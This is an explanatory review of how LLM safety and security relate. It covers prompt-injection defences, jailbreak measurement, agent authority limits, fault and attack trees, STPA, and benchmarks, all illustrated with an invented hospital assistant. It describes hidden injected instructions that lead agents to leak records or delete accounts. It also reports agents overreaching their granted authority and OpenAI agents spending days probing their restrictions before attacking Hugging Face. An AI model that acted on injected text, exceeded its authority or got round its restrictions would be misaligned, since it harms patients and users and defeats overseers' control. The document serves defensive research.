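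Meta SecAlign requires the surrounding software to label untrusted text. The software can do this based only on where the text came from, labelling every web page and incoming email as untrusted without knowing which contain an attack. Li and Zhao also object that the method is circular because the software would have to recognise attacks before it could label them. This objection does not hold for text labelled by source, but it has more force when users paste a document into their own message, because the software may then treat the whole message as trusted. Chen and colleagues say their method offers no protection when an agent has to work out for itself which parts of its input to follow.

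It is unclear whether the improved defence affects a model's ordinary safety. Chen and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, because they assume that the user is honest. Li and Zhao report that Meta SecAlign refused 68.0% of attacks and its base model 79.6%, but these figures seem to come from a different set of 1,000 prompts. They also report exactly 79.6% for the defended model when the software labelled the attack text as untrusted. If both figures are correct, the defence did not lower the refusal rate when used as intended. A convincing test would try the same jailbreaks, not selected for their results, on a model before and after defence training.

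## The case for separate methods

The simplest argument for developing safety and security methods separately at first is that researchers need to measure both kinds of risk reliably before they can study how the two interact. Without such measurements, for example, they can't tell whether a defence against injections makes a model easier to jailbreak. Some researchers go further and argue that a method from one field produces wrong results in the other.

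### Noise and forgery

Lin and colleagues' comparison of a checksum with a message authentication code shows how a method can work in one field and fail in the other. A 32-bit checksum misses a badly garbled message about once in 4.3 billion times, but a forger can get past it every time. A 32-bit message authentication code depends on a secret key, so a forger has to guess and has about one chance in 4.3 billion.

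The checksum works well against the errors it was designed for, but testing it with random noise would never reveal that a forger can defeat it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two fields need different "toolboxes". Their AI safety toolbox includes training on human feedback, confidence thresholds and emergency shutdown, while their AI security toolbox includes access control, encryption and checks on training data.

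However, the authentication code also detects noise, since a garbled message will not match its code. A sender who could use only one would choose the authentication code over the checksum. Checksums are still used because they take little computation and need no secret key, and because related error-correcting codes let the receiver repair a garbled message instead of rejecting it. With LLM systems, it is rarely obvious in advance whether a security tool will also prevent accidents, so engineers have to test it against both attacks and accidents.

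### Average loss and worst-case loss

Qi and colleagues describe the same difference mathematically. Safety work usually tries to make the average loss as small as possible, and security work tries to do the same with the largest loss that an attacker can cause:

Safety: min over θ of E_{x∼D}[L(θ, x)]

Security: min over θ of max_{x∈S} L(θ, x)

Here θ is everything the developers can adjust, x is an input, and L(θ, x) is the loss when the system receives that input. D describes how often each input occurs in ordinary use, and E means the average over those inputs. S is the set of inputs an attacker can supply.

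Suppose the hospital's assistant handles 100,000 ordinary requests a day and has a fault that one request in a million triggers. The fault appears about once every ten days on average. A tester who tries 100,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. But an attacker who knows the triggering input and can send it will cause the fault every time.

The two calculations can also lead engineers to repair different faults first. Suppose this rare fault costs the hospital £1,000 each time, and a more common fault costs only £20 each time but affects one request in 1,000. In ordinary use, the rare fault costs an average of £100 a day and the common one £2,000, so an engineer who wants to reduce the average loss repairs the common one first. An engineer who wants to reduce the worst loss starts with the rare one. An attacker who triggers the rare fault twice a day costs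 the hospital as much as the common fault.

One could try to merge the two calculations by estimating what share of requests will come from attackers. Qi and colleagues think past data are a poor guide to that share, because attackers keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point. Accident rates are steadier once engineers have identified the causes, although a rare, unforeseen accident can still make the estimate wrong.

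Most alignment training follows the safety formula. Developers collect a large set of dangerous requests and train the model to answer fewer of them, which reduces the average loss over that set. Adversarial training follows the security formula, because the algorithm repeatedly searches for the most damaging input and trains the model on it. Researchers also judge the results differently. A safety measure is a success if it prevents most accidents, but security researchers often stop trusting a defence once one attack designed for it works.

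The literal worst case is not much use for comparing models, because a single successful input brings the loss to its maximum, and with enough effort testers can find such an input for most models. In practice, testers limit the attacker's knowledge or number of attempts. The Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 worsened steeply as attackers made more attempts, which shows how a measure can move from the average towards the worst case.

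### Studying guardrails apart from harm

A guardrail is a measure meant to keep a model from producing harmful output, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. Qi and colleagues recommend treating whether attackers can break a guardrail as a separate question from what harm might follow. Researchers can then find weak guardrails before a break does serious damage, and they don't have to agree on how dangerous a particular answer would be.

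Qi and colleagues expected the hazards of jailbreaks to grow as models became more powerful, even if jailbreaks did little harm in 2024. In July 2026, Rescorla wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models could mount sophisticated cyber attacks. The early work on jailbreaks therefore looks more useful now than it did to its critics.

A count of broken guardrails, however, ignores the consequences of each break. An attack that gets a model to write a rude poem counts the same as one that produces working malware, so a developer who goes by the count may fix the less harmful problem first. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) defines the two fields by their methods, with security working against adversaries and safety against accidents, but adds that safety is the main motivation for security. Deciding which breaks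 matter therefore still requires assessing the harm they could cause.

A guardrail that attackers can bypass may still prevent accidents. Suppose the hospital's assistant would state a dangerous dose by mistake in 100 of every million answers, and a filter catches 95 of them. If attackers can always rephrase a request to avoid the filter, it fails as a security measure, but patients still receive 95% fewer dangerous answers by accident. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of image recognition by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who found that a defence attackers had already defeated still made a model considerably better at handling ordinary distortions. A company that discards every defence an attacker can beat may therefore lose some that prevent accidents.

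A safety programme may not cover attacks. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the uses of "security" were in a discussion of attacks on the model. Word counts are crude evidence, but regulators have met the same problem with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage risks, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

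Attacks and accidents sometimes expose the same gap in a guardrail. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that developers often train guardrails on ordinary text in only a few languages, so an attacker can get past them by using a less common language or format. An honest user who writes in one of those languages may lose the same protection unintentionally. Filling the gap would then improve both security and safety, though testers who try only typical requests might never find it.

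### Khlaaf's distinction between alignment, safety and security

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that AI developers have taken words from older engineering fields without the methods behind them. In her 2023 paper, she treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves. A system can meet that requirement and still be unsafe, as her example of the lane-changing car showed. Security is a further question about what outside people or conditions could do to the system.

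Security teams often begin with a threat model and score each weakness by how likely and how severe an attack on it would be. Khlaaf considers this method unsuitable for measuring the harm a system does to others. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives worse advice to patients who write poor English. A threat model would probably miss the problem because there is no attacker, no stolen data and no weakness to score. A safety assessment would include it because it begins with the ways patients could be harmed.

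She makes a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation notices it and responds. AI developers use the term to mean probing a model for harmful answers and then retraining it, which she would call stress testing. A customer who hears that a company has red-teamed its product may wrongly conclude that the company is ready for an attack. Her criticism is slightly out of date, since competitions such as Gray Swan's now test models against determined attackers, but they still don't test whether a company's staff would notice an intrusion. That omission is serious, because OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days before the attack on Hugging Face.

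Khlaaf's work also raises a difficulty for the safety formula. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail because parts wear out more or less at random. Software failures are systematic: a flaw causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. The average loss therefore depends on how often those conditions occur, and nobody knows the distribution D for a model that people use for everything from poetry to medicine.

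As a remedy, she borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. The domain describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Likewise, an assessment of the hospital's assistant might cover summarising staff email but not advising patients, which would need its own assessment. Specifying the domain narrows D enough for the average to be meaningful, but it doesn't stop an attacker from sending inputs from outside the domain.

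Older safety standards also show how low an acceptable average failure rate can be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces the four safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical systems. A protective function at level 1, the least strict, may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, while one at level 4 may fail 0.001% to 0.01% of the time. A filter that misses 5% of dangerous doses would fall within the level 1 range, but that measured rate alone would not earn it the level, because software developers have to use rigorous methods to qualify.

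### Harm in an answer and harm in an action

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao instead distinguish harm in a model's output from harm that arises when an agent does something it has no authority to do. A model can prevent harmful output, such as an insult or instructions for a weapon, by refusing to write it. But the same command to delete an account may be proper when an administrator wants it and improper when a trainee does, so nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is harmful.

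They write auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses and A for the authority that the user granted. A safe action has to meet three conditions:

- Competence: the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint: auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning that the action uses no authority outside the grant.
- Resistance: the action does not carry out an attacker's instruction.

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant to summarise one patient's latest letter, and the letter contains a hidden instruction from an outsider.

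| What the assistant does | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the whole ward's records, then summarises the letter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises the letter and sends the record outside | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the nurse a false summary, as the hidden text asks | No | Yes | No |

Li and Zhao complain that researchers usually score agents on whether they refuse when they should and comply when they should. Such a score would separate only the refusal from the other four responses. The complaint is fair for restraint, which few tests measure, but it overstates how crude current testing is. For instance, when Chen and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo, they recorded separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. These two measures roughly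 correspond to competence and resistance.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises another framework with a similar view of harmful actions. The framework checks whether the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, whether each action serves that objective, whether the command came from an authenticated source, and whether data stayed where it belonged. Whether an action is a violation therefore depends on who caused it and why, as well as on the action itself.

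Li and Zhao conclude that developers cannot build this kind of safety into a model's weights and should enforce it with software outside the model. The model would propose an action, and the software would compare it with the granted authority and check where the instruction came from. The software could allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. They also suggest that such software would let developers skip defence training.

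### Whether a model can learn restraint

The strong form of the claim, that training can never teach a model to stay within its authority, holds only if the model's input does not reveal what that authority is. That is sometimes true. If an administrator and a trainee both ask the model to remove old accounts, and it sees only the same words from each, it cannot treat the two requests differently. But if the developer states in the system prompt who is asking, the inputs differ, and a model can learn to respond differently to them.

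Even if both users' inputs are identical, the model could learn to do only what both users may do, such as listing the old accounts, or to ask for confirmation. It would then always show restraint, but would sometimes fail to finish an administrator's task. The model can therefore learn restraint without the missing information, but competence and restraint cannot both be guaranteed.

Li and Zhao write that action safety "cannot be installed in the weights", but one of their two central claims is only that it is "hard to learn". They also list as an open problem how much of the granted authority a model could infer. Three months earlier, in *The Autonomy Tax*, they had proposed training agents on complete tasks with a heavy penalty for early failures, which would make little sense if training could not help.

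Their evidence supports the weaker claim that current training fails. The results on defence training come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues later avoided most of the damage by changing the training examples. In FORTIS, the excess-authority study, models often overreached even with written limits in front of them when choosing tools, so missing information cannot explain those failures. But no one had trained these models to prefer the narrowest tool. In other experiments, a reminder about approval or a note forbidding access made models hold back far more often.

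*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* describes an agent with a tool that deletes user accounts. Li and Zhao write that when retrieved content contains a request to delete an account, the undefended model refuses but the defended model carries it out "78% of the time across such attacks". The figure comes from *The Autonomy Tax*, where it is the share of all social-engineering prompts that got past one defended model, Llama 3 with StruQ, compared with 22% for the undefended model. The deletion is a single example from that paper, which presents it as a direct request and shows no retrieved document. The 78% cannot be a rate over repeated trials of that request, because its researchers set the models to always give the most probable answer. The comparison with 22% also cannot show that the defended model is less safe overall, because of how they selected the prompts.

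Li and Zhao's evidence against labelling untrusted text has a similar problem. They write that Meta SecAlign, the only defence that uses such labels, does worse than an undefended model in deployment. In the source, it did worse only when the software left the attacks unlabelled. In a separate test, the researchers labelled every tool result as untrusted, without first working out which ones contained attack-like phrases. The agent completed 89.7% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% for the undefended Llama 3. They counted the lack of any refusal or warning as a failure. But an agent that finishes the user's task and ignores a planted phrase has behaved correctly by the three conditions they published in June.

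Training-based defences may still improve. *ReasAlign* (2026) presents a newer one that trains a model to reason about possible injections. It also gives a practical reason to keep some protection inside the model. An external detector usually halts the whole task when it finds an attack, whereas a well-trained model can ignore the attack and continue.

The recommendation to enforce authority outside the model doesn't depend on the strong claim, because a written rule is easier to check than a model's behaviour. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes CaMeL, a system that uses one model to process trusted instructions and another to handle untrusted data, while a separate program enforces rules about how that data may be used. But these rules are difficult to write for open-ended tasks, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

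An authority check also cannot catch the false summary in the last row of the table, because the assistant is allowed to write summaries, even one that misleads the nurse. Preventing this requires a model that recognises and ignores the hidden text, or software that keeps the text from influencing the summary. Developers who removed defence training because they had good access controls would leave patients exposed to harm from bad information.

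### Objections to separate methods

Engineers who choose their method according to whether an attacker is present need to know whether one is, and often they don't. The national security think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools detect and limit both problems. It adds that misalignment can arise in training without an adversary and may get worse as models become more capable, so the causes differ even when the behavior is similar.

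The choice of formula should depend on whether anything is searching for a weakness, not on human intent. No outsider directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the intent-based definition classes the episode as a safety failure, which engineers would normally analyze using averages. But the agents spent days searching for ways around their restrictions, and an agent that searches for a rare weakness can find it far more often than chance would suggest, just as an attacker can. The worst case therefore matters whether the search comes from a criminal, a crowd of curious users or the model itself.

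Another objection is that one control can prevent both kinds of failure, so it makes little sense for two teams to build it separately. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a perfectly aligned model can still take a dangerous action if the surrounding system allows it, while an attacker who has hijacked a model through prompt injection gains nothing if the system blocks the action. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, includes both attacks on agents and accidental harm from misaligned agents in "agentic security".

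Safety and security engineers may need to test the same control separately, because it can pass one test and fail the other. If a hospital blocks all email to outside addresses, a safety engineer would measure how many misdirected records this stops and how many urgent messages to other hospitals it delays. A security engineer would look for any remaining way to get a record out, even one that a nurse would be very unlikely to find by accident.

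The most serious objection is that separate tests alone can miss interactions between security and safety. Meng and colleagues found many cases in which a defence against one risk increased another. Lin and colleagues add that emergency shutdown, a safety measure, needs protection from attackers. Suppose an agent starts a dangerous action in one task in 1,000, and its stop button fails once in 100 uses. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in one task in 100,000. But an intruder who can misdirect the agent and disable the button can cause both failures at once. Even if both separate figures are correct, multiplying them would then understate the danger.

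### Separate first or separate always

The main advocates of separate methods do not claim that safety and security should always remain separate, which is the view these objections defeat. Lin and colleagues want engineers to consider both from the start of a design and to form teams with expertise in each. Khlaaf writes that threat models can fit inside a larger safety assessment, since an attack is one possible cause of harm. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that giving security threats priority over safety hazards will make failures worse, because the two are closely related. Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's 2023 paper, announced a new service combining safety and security methods a week later in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023).

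Researchers can define safety and security separately and still study them together. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, distinguish undesirable behaviour from adversarial threats, then study security by its effect on users' safety.

The remaining disagreement is about timing. Researchers need sound separate measures before they can interpret an interaction, because a change in a bad measure may mean nothing. But if they finish the separate work before looking for interactions, they may find problems only after other people have adopted the defence. SecAlign appeared in 2024 with good results against injections and little apparent loss of usefulness, but researchers didn't report how badly it could disable agents until 2026. Its developers could have run an ordinary agent benchmark alongside the attack tests from the beginning, without waiting for a general theory of how safety and security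 interact.

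## The case for joint analysis, and the methods it uses

People who favour joint analysis want to find side effects like SecAlign's before a defence goes into use. They argue mainly that attackers can disable safety measures, that a fix for one kind of failure can cause the other, and that the same harm can happen by accident or through an attack. Engineers studied these problems in factories, aircraft and power plants before LLMs became common, and researchers now apply some of those engineers' methods to agents.

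### What separate analyses can miss

Safety often depends on security because attackers have reasons to target safety measures. Alignment training can teach a model to refuse a plain request for help with a crime, but as Qi and colleagues point out, a determined criminal will keep rewording the request until the model complies. Preventing this misuse therefore requires both alignment training and some defense against attempts to bypass the refusals it teaches.

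They give watermarking as another example. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text or images as AI-generated. It works well when nobody tries to remove it, but an attacker who knows enough about the system can find an unwatermarked passage with the same meaning as any watermarked one. A law that required watermarks would help readers recognise most AI-generated text but would do little to stop a skilled propagandist.

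Qi and colleagues say only that security is often a precondition of safety. For example, an unsecured reminder to check the dose will keep helping nurses if nobody has a reason to tamper with it. The argument is strongest for measures that attackers can reach and would gain from disabling, such as filters.

The second argument is that a safety fix can undo a security fix, and vice versa. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues note in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (2021) that sensors used to monitor a power plant also give hackers more ways in, and that a password protecting patients' data can delay a doctor in an emergency. Karanikas (2018) mentions the locked cockpit door, which keeps hijackers out but can keep out a crew member who needs to get in. In machine learning, training a classifier to withstand altered inputs can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Meng and colleagues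 measured many such side effects in small language models.

These conflicts can arise at any stage of a system's development or deployment, and *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* classifies them by stage. For example, a hospital's security staff may want to install an urgent update the same day, while its safety engineers want to retest the system first.

The third argument is that accidents and attacks can cause the same harm. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary calendar assistant whose user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the assistant moves the meeting and reveals the private details in an email to the user's colleagues. The paper also cites a real case on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which injected instructions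 led an agent to publish private data. Only the second case involved an attacker, but a rule about where private data may go could have prevented both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise define a vulnerability as a weakness that can be "exploited or accidentally triggered".

These arguments show what separate analyses can miss, but not that a joint analysis misses less in practice. Researchers could establish that only by trying both approaches on the same systems.

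### Four relations between requirements

*Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou, 2010) distinguished four relations between safety and security requirements. The examples in the table are from the invented hospital.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | One requirement can hold only if the other does | Safe advice about a dose requires a patient record that nobody has tampered with |
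| Mutual reinforcement | Meeting one requirement helps to meet the other | A log of sent messages helps staff trace both mistakes and intrusions |
| Conflict | Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet | Approval before every message prevents leaks but delays urgent records |
| Independence | Neither requirement affects the other | Encrypting old backups does not change how the assistant words its dose warnings |

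The first three relations are forms of coupling. Conditional dependence also makes a cascade possible, because failing to meet the security requirement can cause a failure to meet the safety requirement.

Kolb and colleagues illustrate conflict between safety and security with a door that is dangerous in a fire if locked but lets burglars in if unlocked. In one of their mathematical models, the door must open whenever there is a fire and stay shut whenever there is a burglary. Both requirements can hold only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time. A fire officer and a locksmith working separately could each write a sensible requirement without noticing that the two together depend on this unrealistic assumption.

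The conflict between safety and security depends on the design. A door that opens freely from the inside but needs a key from the outside avoids most of it, so finding a conflict can lead engineers to a better design instead of a compromise. A new design may have its own weaknesses. For instance, if the fire alarm releases the lock, a burglar can set off the alarm to get in.

Two events A and B are independent in the sense of the table if they are statistically independent, meaning P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and neither reinforces the other. Kolb and colleagues add the second condition because statistically independent events can still affect how dangerous each other is. For example, the arrival of a hidden instruction and a fault in the hospital's mail filter might be statistically independent, but if a leak requires both, preventing either one makes the other less dangerous. After reviewing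 14 methods of joint analysis, Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interaction between safety and security was "still ill-understood".

### Trees that combine faults and attacks

Seven of the 14 methods combine fault trees with attack trees. A fault tree, a diagram engineers have used since the 1960s, has an accident at the top and its possible causes below. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one cause is enough under an OR gate. Attack trees, which date from the 1990s, work the same way but have an attacker's goal at the top.

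In a combined tree for the hospital, the top event might be a record reaching someone with no right to see it. An OR gate joins an accidental branch and a hostile one. In the accidental branch, the assistant picks the wrong address and the outgoing mail filter misses the mistake. In the hostile branch, a hidden instruction arrives, the model follows it, and the filter misses the message.

Each branch is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is just enough to cause the event at the top. The filter's failure is in both sets, so a better filter would reduce both risks. A safety team that drew only the accidental branch, or a security team that drew only the hostile one, would underestimate the benefit of improving the filter.

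The calculation needs care because the two kinds of tree usually treat OR gates differently:

Fault tree: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Attack tree: P(A or B) = the larger of P(A) and P(B)

Suppose the accidental branch has a 1% chance of causing a leak in a given month and the hostile branch has a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the fault-tree rule gives a 5.95% chance of a leak. The attack-tree rule gives 5% because it ignores the less likely branch, which here is the accidental one. That rule suits an attacker who can try only one of several routes and so chooses the best. It is unsuitable for combining attacks with accidents, and it underestimates the risk even for attacks alone if the attacker can try several routes.

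Simple trees also leave out the order of events. Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMP), the method in the 2010 paper, include it by letting one event trigger another and letting each event move between states. An attack, for example, may have not started, be under way or have succeeded. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* applies this method to a pipeline and ranks both accidental and malicious risks to its safety.

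The pipeline was one of the few realistic examples Kolb and colleagues found. Most of the others were small illustrations, and none of the 14 methods introduced a new way to represent or measure the interaction between safety and security. Engineers could put faults and attacks in the same diagram, but there was little evidence that this improved their decisions about large systems.

### Starting from the loss

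Young and Leveson, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, observe that safety and security professionals are both trying to prevent losses. Their approach uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method common in aviation. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then describe the system as a set of controllers (people, programs or organisations) that issue commands and receive feedback.

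For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could contribute to a loss. The controller might give the command when it should not, fail to give it when it should, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop too soon. The analysts then look for causes. The security version, STPA-Sec, differs only in this last step, where analysts consider deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

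Controllers often give a harmful command because they misunderstand the situation. A missile crew may fire on a friendly aircraft that it believes is hostile, and the result is the same whether its radar malfunctioned or an enemy faked the signal. Such accidents can also happen when every part of the equipment works as intended, which makes them hard to find with a tree of component failures.

Leveson (2020) goes further and proposes a single definition covering both safety and security. She argues that people choose definitions and should judge them by how well they help solve the problem. A single definition may well help engineers prevent losses, but like other broad definitions, it is less useful for studying whether one kind of failure causes the other.

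### The hospital assistant

The hospital wants to prevent two losses. A patient may suffer because private information reached the wrong person, as in the original example, where the employer dismissed the patient, or because a doctor did not receive important information in time. The assistant's command to send a record can contribute to either loss.

| What goes wrong | Accidental cause | Hostile cause |
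|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends a record to someone with no right to it | Two doctors have the same surname, and it picks the wrong one | An outsider's email contains a hidden instruction |
| It does not send a record that a specialist needs | It mistakes a genuine request for an attack | A hidden instruction tells it to ignore the specialist |
| It sends the record too late | The nurse who must approve the message is busy | An attacker floods the nurse with requests for approval |
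| It keeps sending updates for too long | Nobody cancels them when the patient changes doctor | A former employee keeps an old mailbox open to receive them |

In both versions of the first row, the assistant is wrong about who should receive the record. The hospital can therefore prevent both failures by requiring software outside the model to release a record only to recipients whom the hospital has verified as involved in that patient's care. This would block the messages to the wrong doctor and to the outsider without anyone having to work out which was an attack.

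With this requirement in place, an attacker may try to add an address to the verified list or break into a verified doctor's mailbox. The hospital has to control who can edit the list, so safety again depends on security. It also has to keep the list up to date, or the software will block records that a new specialist needs.

Having a nurse approve every message is harder, because it can conflict with a requirement that urgent records arrive within, say, five minutes. If the assistant sends 200 records a day, ten of them urgent, and approval takes 15 minutes, all ten urgent records will be late. Suppose the hospital instead requires approval only when the recipient is not on the verified list, and this applies to 20 records, one of them urgent. The other nine urgent records can then go at once.

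Asking for fewer approvals may also improve security. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who see too many confirmation requests stop paying attention to them. A nurse who approves 200 messages a day may also approve an attacker's message, so the strictest rule could be worse for both safety and security.

The last urgent record needs an emergency procedure. The nurse could release it personally, and the hospital could review the decision afterwards. The nurse should confirm the emergency by another route, such as a phone call, because an attacker can write "urgent" in an email.

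STPA also covers the false summary that access controls miss, because a summary is feedback that the nurse will act on. An analyst could, for example, require the software to show the original message beside any summary that mentions a change in treatment.

These methods don't guarantee a complete analysis, because the analyst has to think of each cause. An analyst who forgets about old mailboxes, for example, will leave that risk in place.

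### Hazard analysis of LLM systems

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to LLM tools that help engineers carry out safety analyses. The hazards it identifies include emailing a report with unresolved errors, failing to log a call to the model, and using a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis. If an attacker altered a description and the tool also failed to log what the model received, investigators would have trouble finding the cause. But identifying these hazards does not establish how often they would occur together.

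Doshi and colleagues use a similar analysis to write rules that software can enforce. They derive two requirements for the calendar assistant. Its emails must not reveal private information without the user's permission, and it must promptly tell all attendees when an event changes. The first becomes a rule about where data may flow, and the second becomes a rule that the assistant must email each attendee after every change.

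The software would check each action before the assistant carried it out. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically, and ask the user about the rest. To apply the rules, it would need labels showing whether data is private, whether its source is trustworthy, and what each tool can do.

They tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that break a rule. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data in an email. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. This result addresses the interaction directly because it shows that the privacy rule still allowed notification.

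The guarantee applies only to the simplified model and to sequences up to a fixed length. The researchers had not yet built the software for a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since a medical appointment mislabeled "public" would pass the check.

One strict policy they suggest would block all email after the assistant has read the calendar. That would prevent the leak, but the assistant has to read the calendar to find a clash, so the policy would probably also stop it from sending the notices it must send under the second requirement. Checking each requirement separately would not reveal this conflict.

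### NVIDIA's tests of a research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera propose a framework that uses AI agents to attack a system, score the results and defend the system's weakest points. The framework covers accidents as well as attacks. In one example, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work.

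They tried the framework on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and then writes a report in fixed stages. They created 22 attack scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. Some attacks were in the user's request, and others were in the search results. They scored the effect of each attack from 0 to 1 after three stages of writing, mostly with another LLM as the judge.

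The average score for attacks in search results fell from 0.38 after the first stage to 0.17 in the final report. The score for attacks in the user's request hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. Measuring each stage separately shows where an attack loses its effect and therefore where a cascade might stop.

The paper states that the last two stages reduced the risk from search results by 68% and 65%. Reductions of that size would have left a score of about 0.04, but the reported score is 0.17. That score makes sense if 68% and 65% are the shares of the risk that remained after each stage, which would make the total reduction about 55%.

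The difference between the two kinds of attack is also hard to interpret. The attacks in users' requests mostly sought harmful content or personal data, while many of those in search results tried to insert links, bias or false facts. The later stages may have removed links because they were irrelevant, wherever they came from. To tell whether the route or the aim of the attacks explains the difference, the researchers would have had to try the same attacks by both routes.

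They also tested defences. Telling the assistant not to include unrelated links or phrases roughly halved the average score in a few selected scenarios, although at least one attack still succeeded in each. In a separate experiment with 2,200 harmful requests, a filter and additional safety instructions reduced the success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%.

These experiments measured both security and content safety, but with different attacks and defences, so they cannot show whether a defence against one risk changed the other. The first experiment excluded accidental failures, and the harmful requests in the second were also deliberate. The tests therefore covered much less than the framework, which includes mistakes like the cancelled appointment.

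Researchers could look for an interaction between two defences by testing four versions of the same system: one with no defence, two with one defence each, and one with both. Suppose the system produces harmful text in 20% of cases with no defence, 10% with only a content filter, 20% with only an injection defence, and 15% with both. The filter reduces harmful text by ten percentage points alone but by only five when combined with the injection defence. Testing each defence alone would miss this reduction in the filter's effect.

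### Benchmarks that include both kinds of failure

*LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on long tasks. Four of its nine risk categories involve honest users whose instructions are vague or mistaken. The other five involve hostile users, who may split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, invent earlier events or hide instructions in files. Developers can therefore use one benchmark to compare an agent's weaknesses in accidents and attacks.

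The categories do not exactly match the definitions used here. In *LPS-Bench*, the hostile user plants the hidden instructions, whereas in the hospital case an outsider does. Scores for each category alone also cannot show whether one kind of failure causes the other.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test in which the user is honest. In the first, there may be no attacker, and the agent creates a danger through its own mistake, for example by changing the login rules for a whole computer when the user wanted them changed for one person. In the second, which the paper's own benchmark uses, the files or messages the agent handles already contain something harmful. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it has a concrete result, such as leaked credentials or a new unauthorised account. This is closer to measuring a cascade than counting every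 injected instruction the model follows.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) evaluates agents on four benchmarks, including one for harmful user requests and AgentDojo for indirect prompt injections. It reports separate measures because the benchmarks test different properties. *Risky-Bench* (2026) uses "agent safety" to cover both accidental and hostile risks. It argues that scenarios built only to test safety can miss risks that emerge during long, realistic tasks.

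Separate scores can still provide evidence of coupling. If developers change only an agent's defence against injections and its rate of accidental errors rises, the change probably caused the rise. Scoring every run for both kinds of failure would reveal more. For example, researchers could use Li and Zhao's three conditions of competence, restraint and resistance to check whether agents that open too many files also leak more data after an injection.

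### Estimating risk when attackers adapt

A combined estimate can look precise and still be wrong because, as Qi and colleagues warned, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. For example, if the 5% chance of an attack in the hospital's tree came from last year's incidents, it would mean little once the hospital had blocked the route those attackers used.

Kolb and colleagues report that the designers of one combined tree argued that an attack is very unlikely to cause damage if it also requires several rare, independent accidents. That is true if the attacker strikes at random, but an attacker who can tell when the hospital's mail filter has failed will wait until then.

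STPA avoids this problem because it does not need probabilities. The analyst checks whether a command could lead to a loss under bad conditions, which does not depend on how often anyone attacks. A rule that restricts records to verified recipients works equally well against one attempt or a thousand, provided the attacker cannot change the rule or the list of recipients. But a hospital with a limited budget still has to decide which hazards to deal with first, and STPA gives it no probabilities for ranking them.

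Joint analysis can help with that decision without combining everything into one probability. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two versions of the assistant. Version A leaks three records a year by accident and one more to each attacker who targets it. Version B leaks five a year by accident but has resisted every attack in testing. If n attackers target the hospital each year, version A leaks 3 + n records and version B leaks five, so B is better if n is more than two. The hospital can choose without forecasting n exactly, but it will have to reconsider if someone finds a way to attack version B.

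Some combined trees also describe the attacker's money, skill and other resources. Engineers can then estimate the chance of success within a given budget instead of using one figure for every attacker. Tests of agents need similar detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that benchmarks can cover only some attacks and that attacks, tools and models keep changing. It recommends reporting task performance alongside attack results, and stating the versions tested, the agent's permissions, its computing budget and the sources the system trusts. A hospital that later gives its assistant a new tool can then tell that the old result no longer applies.

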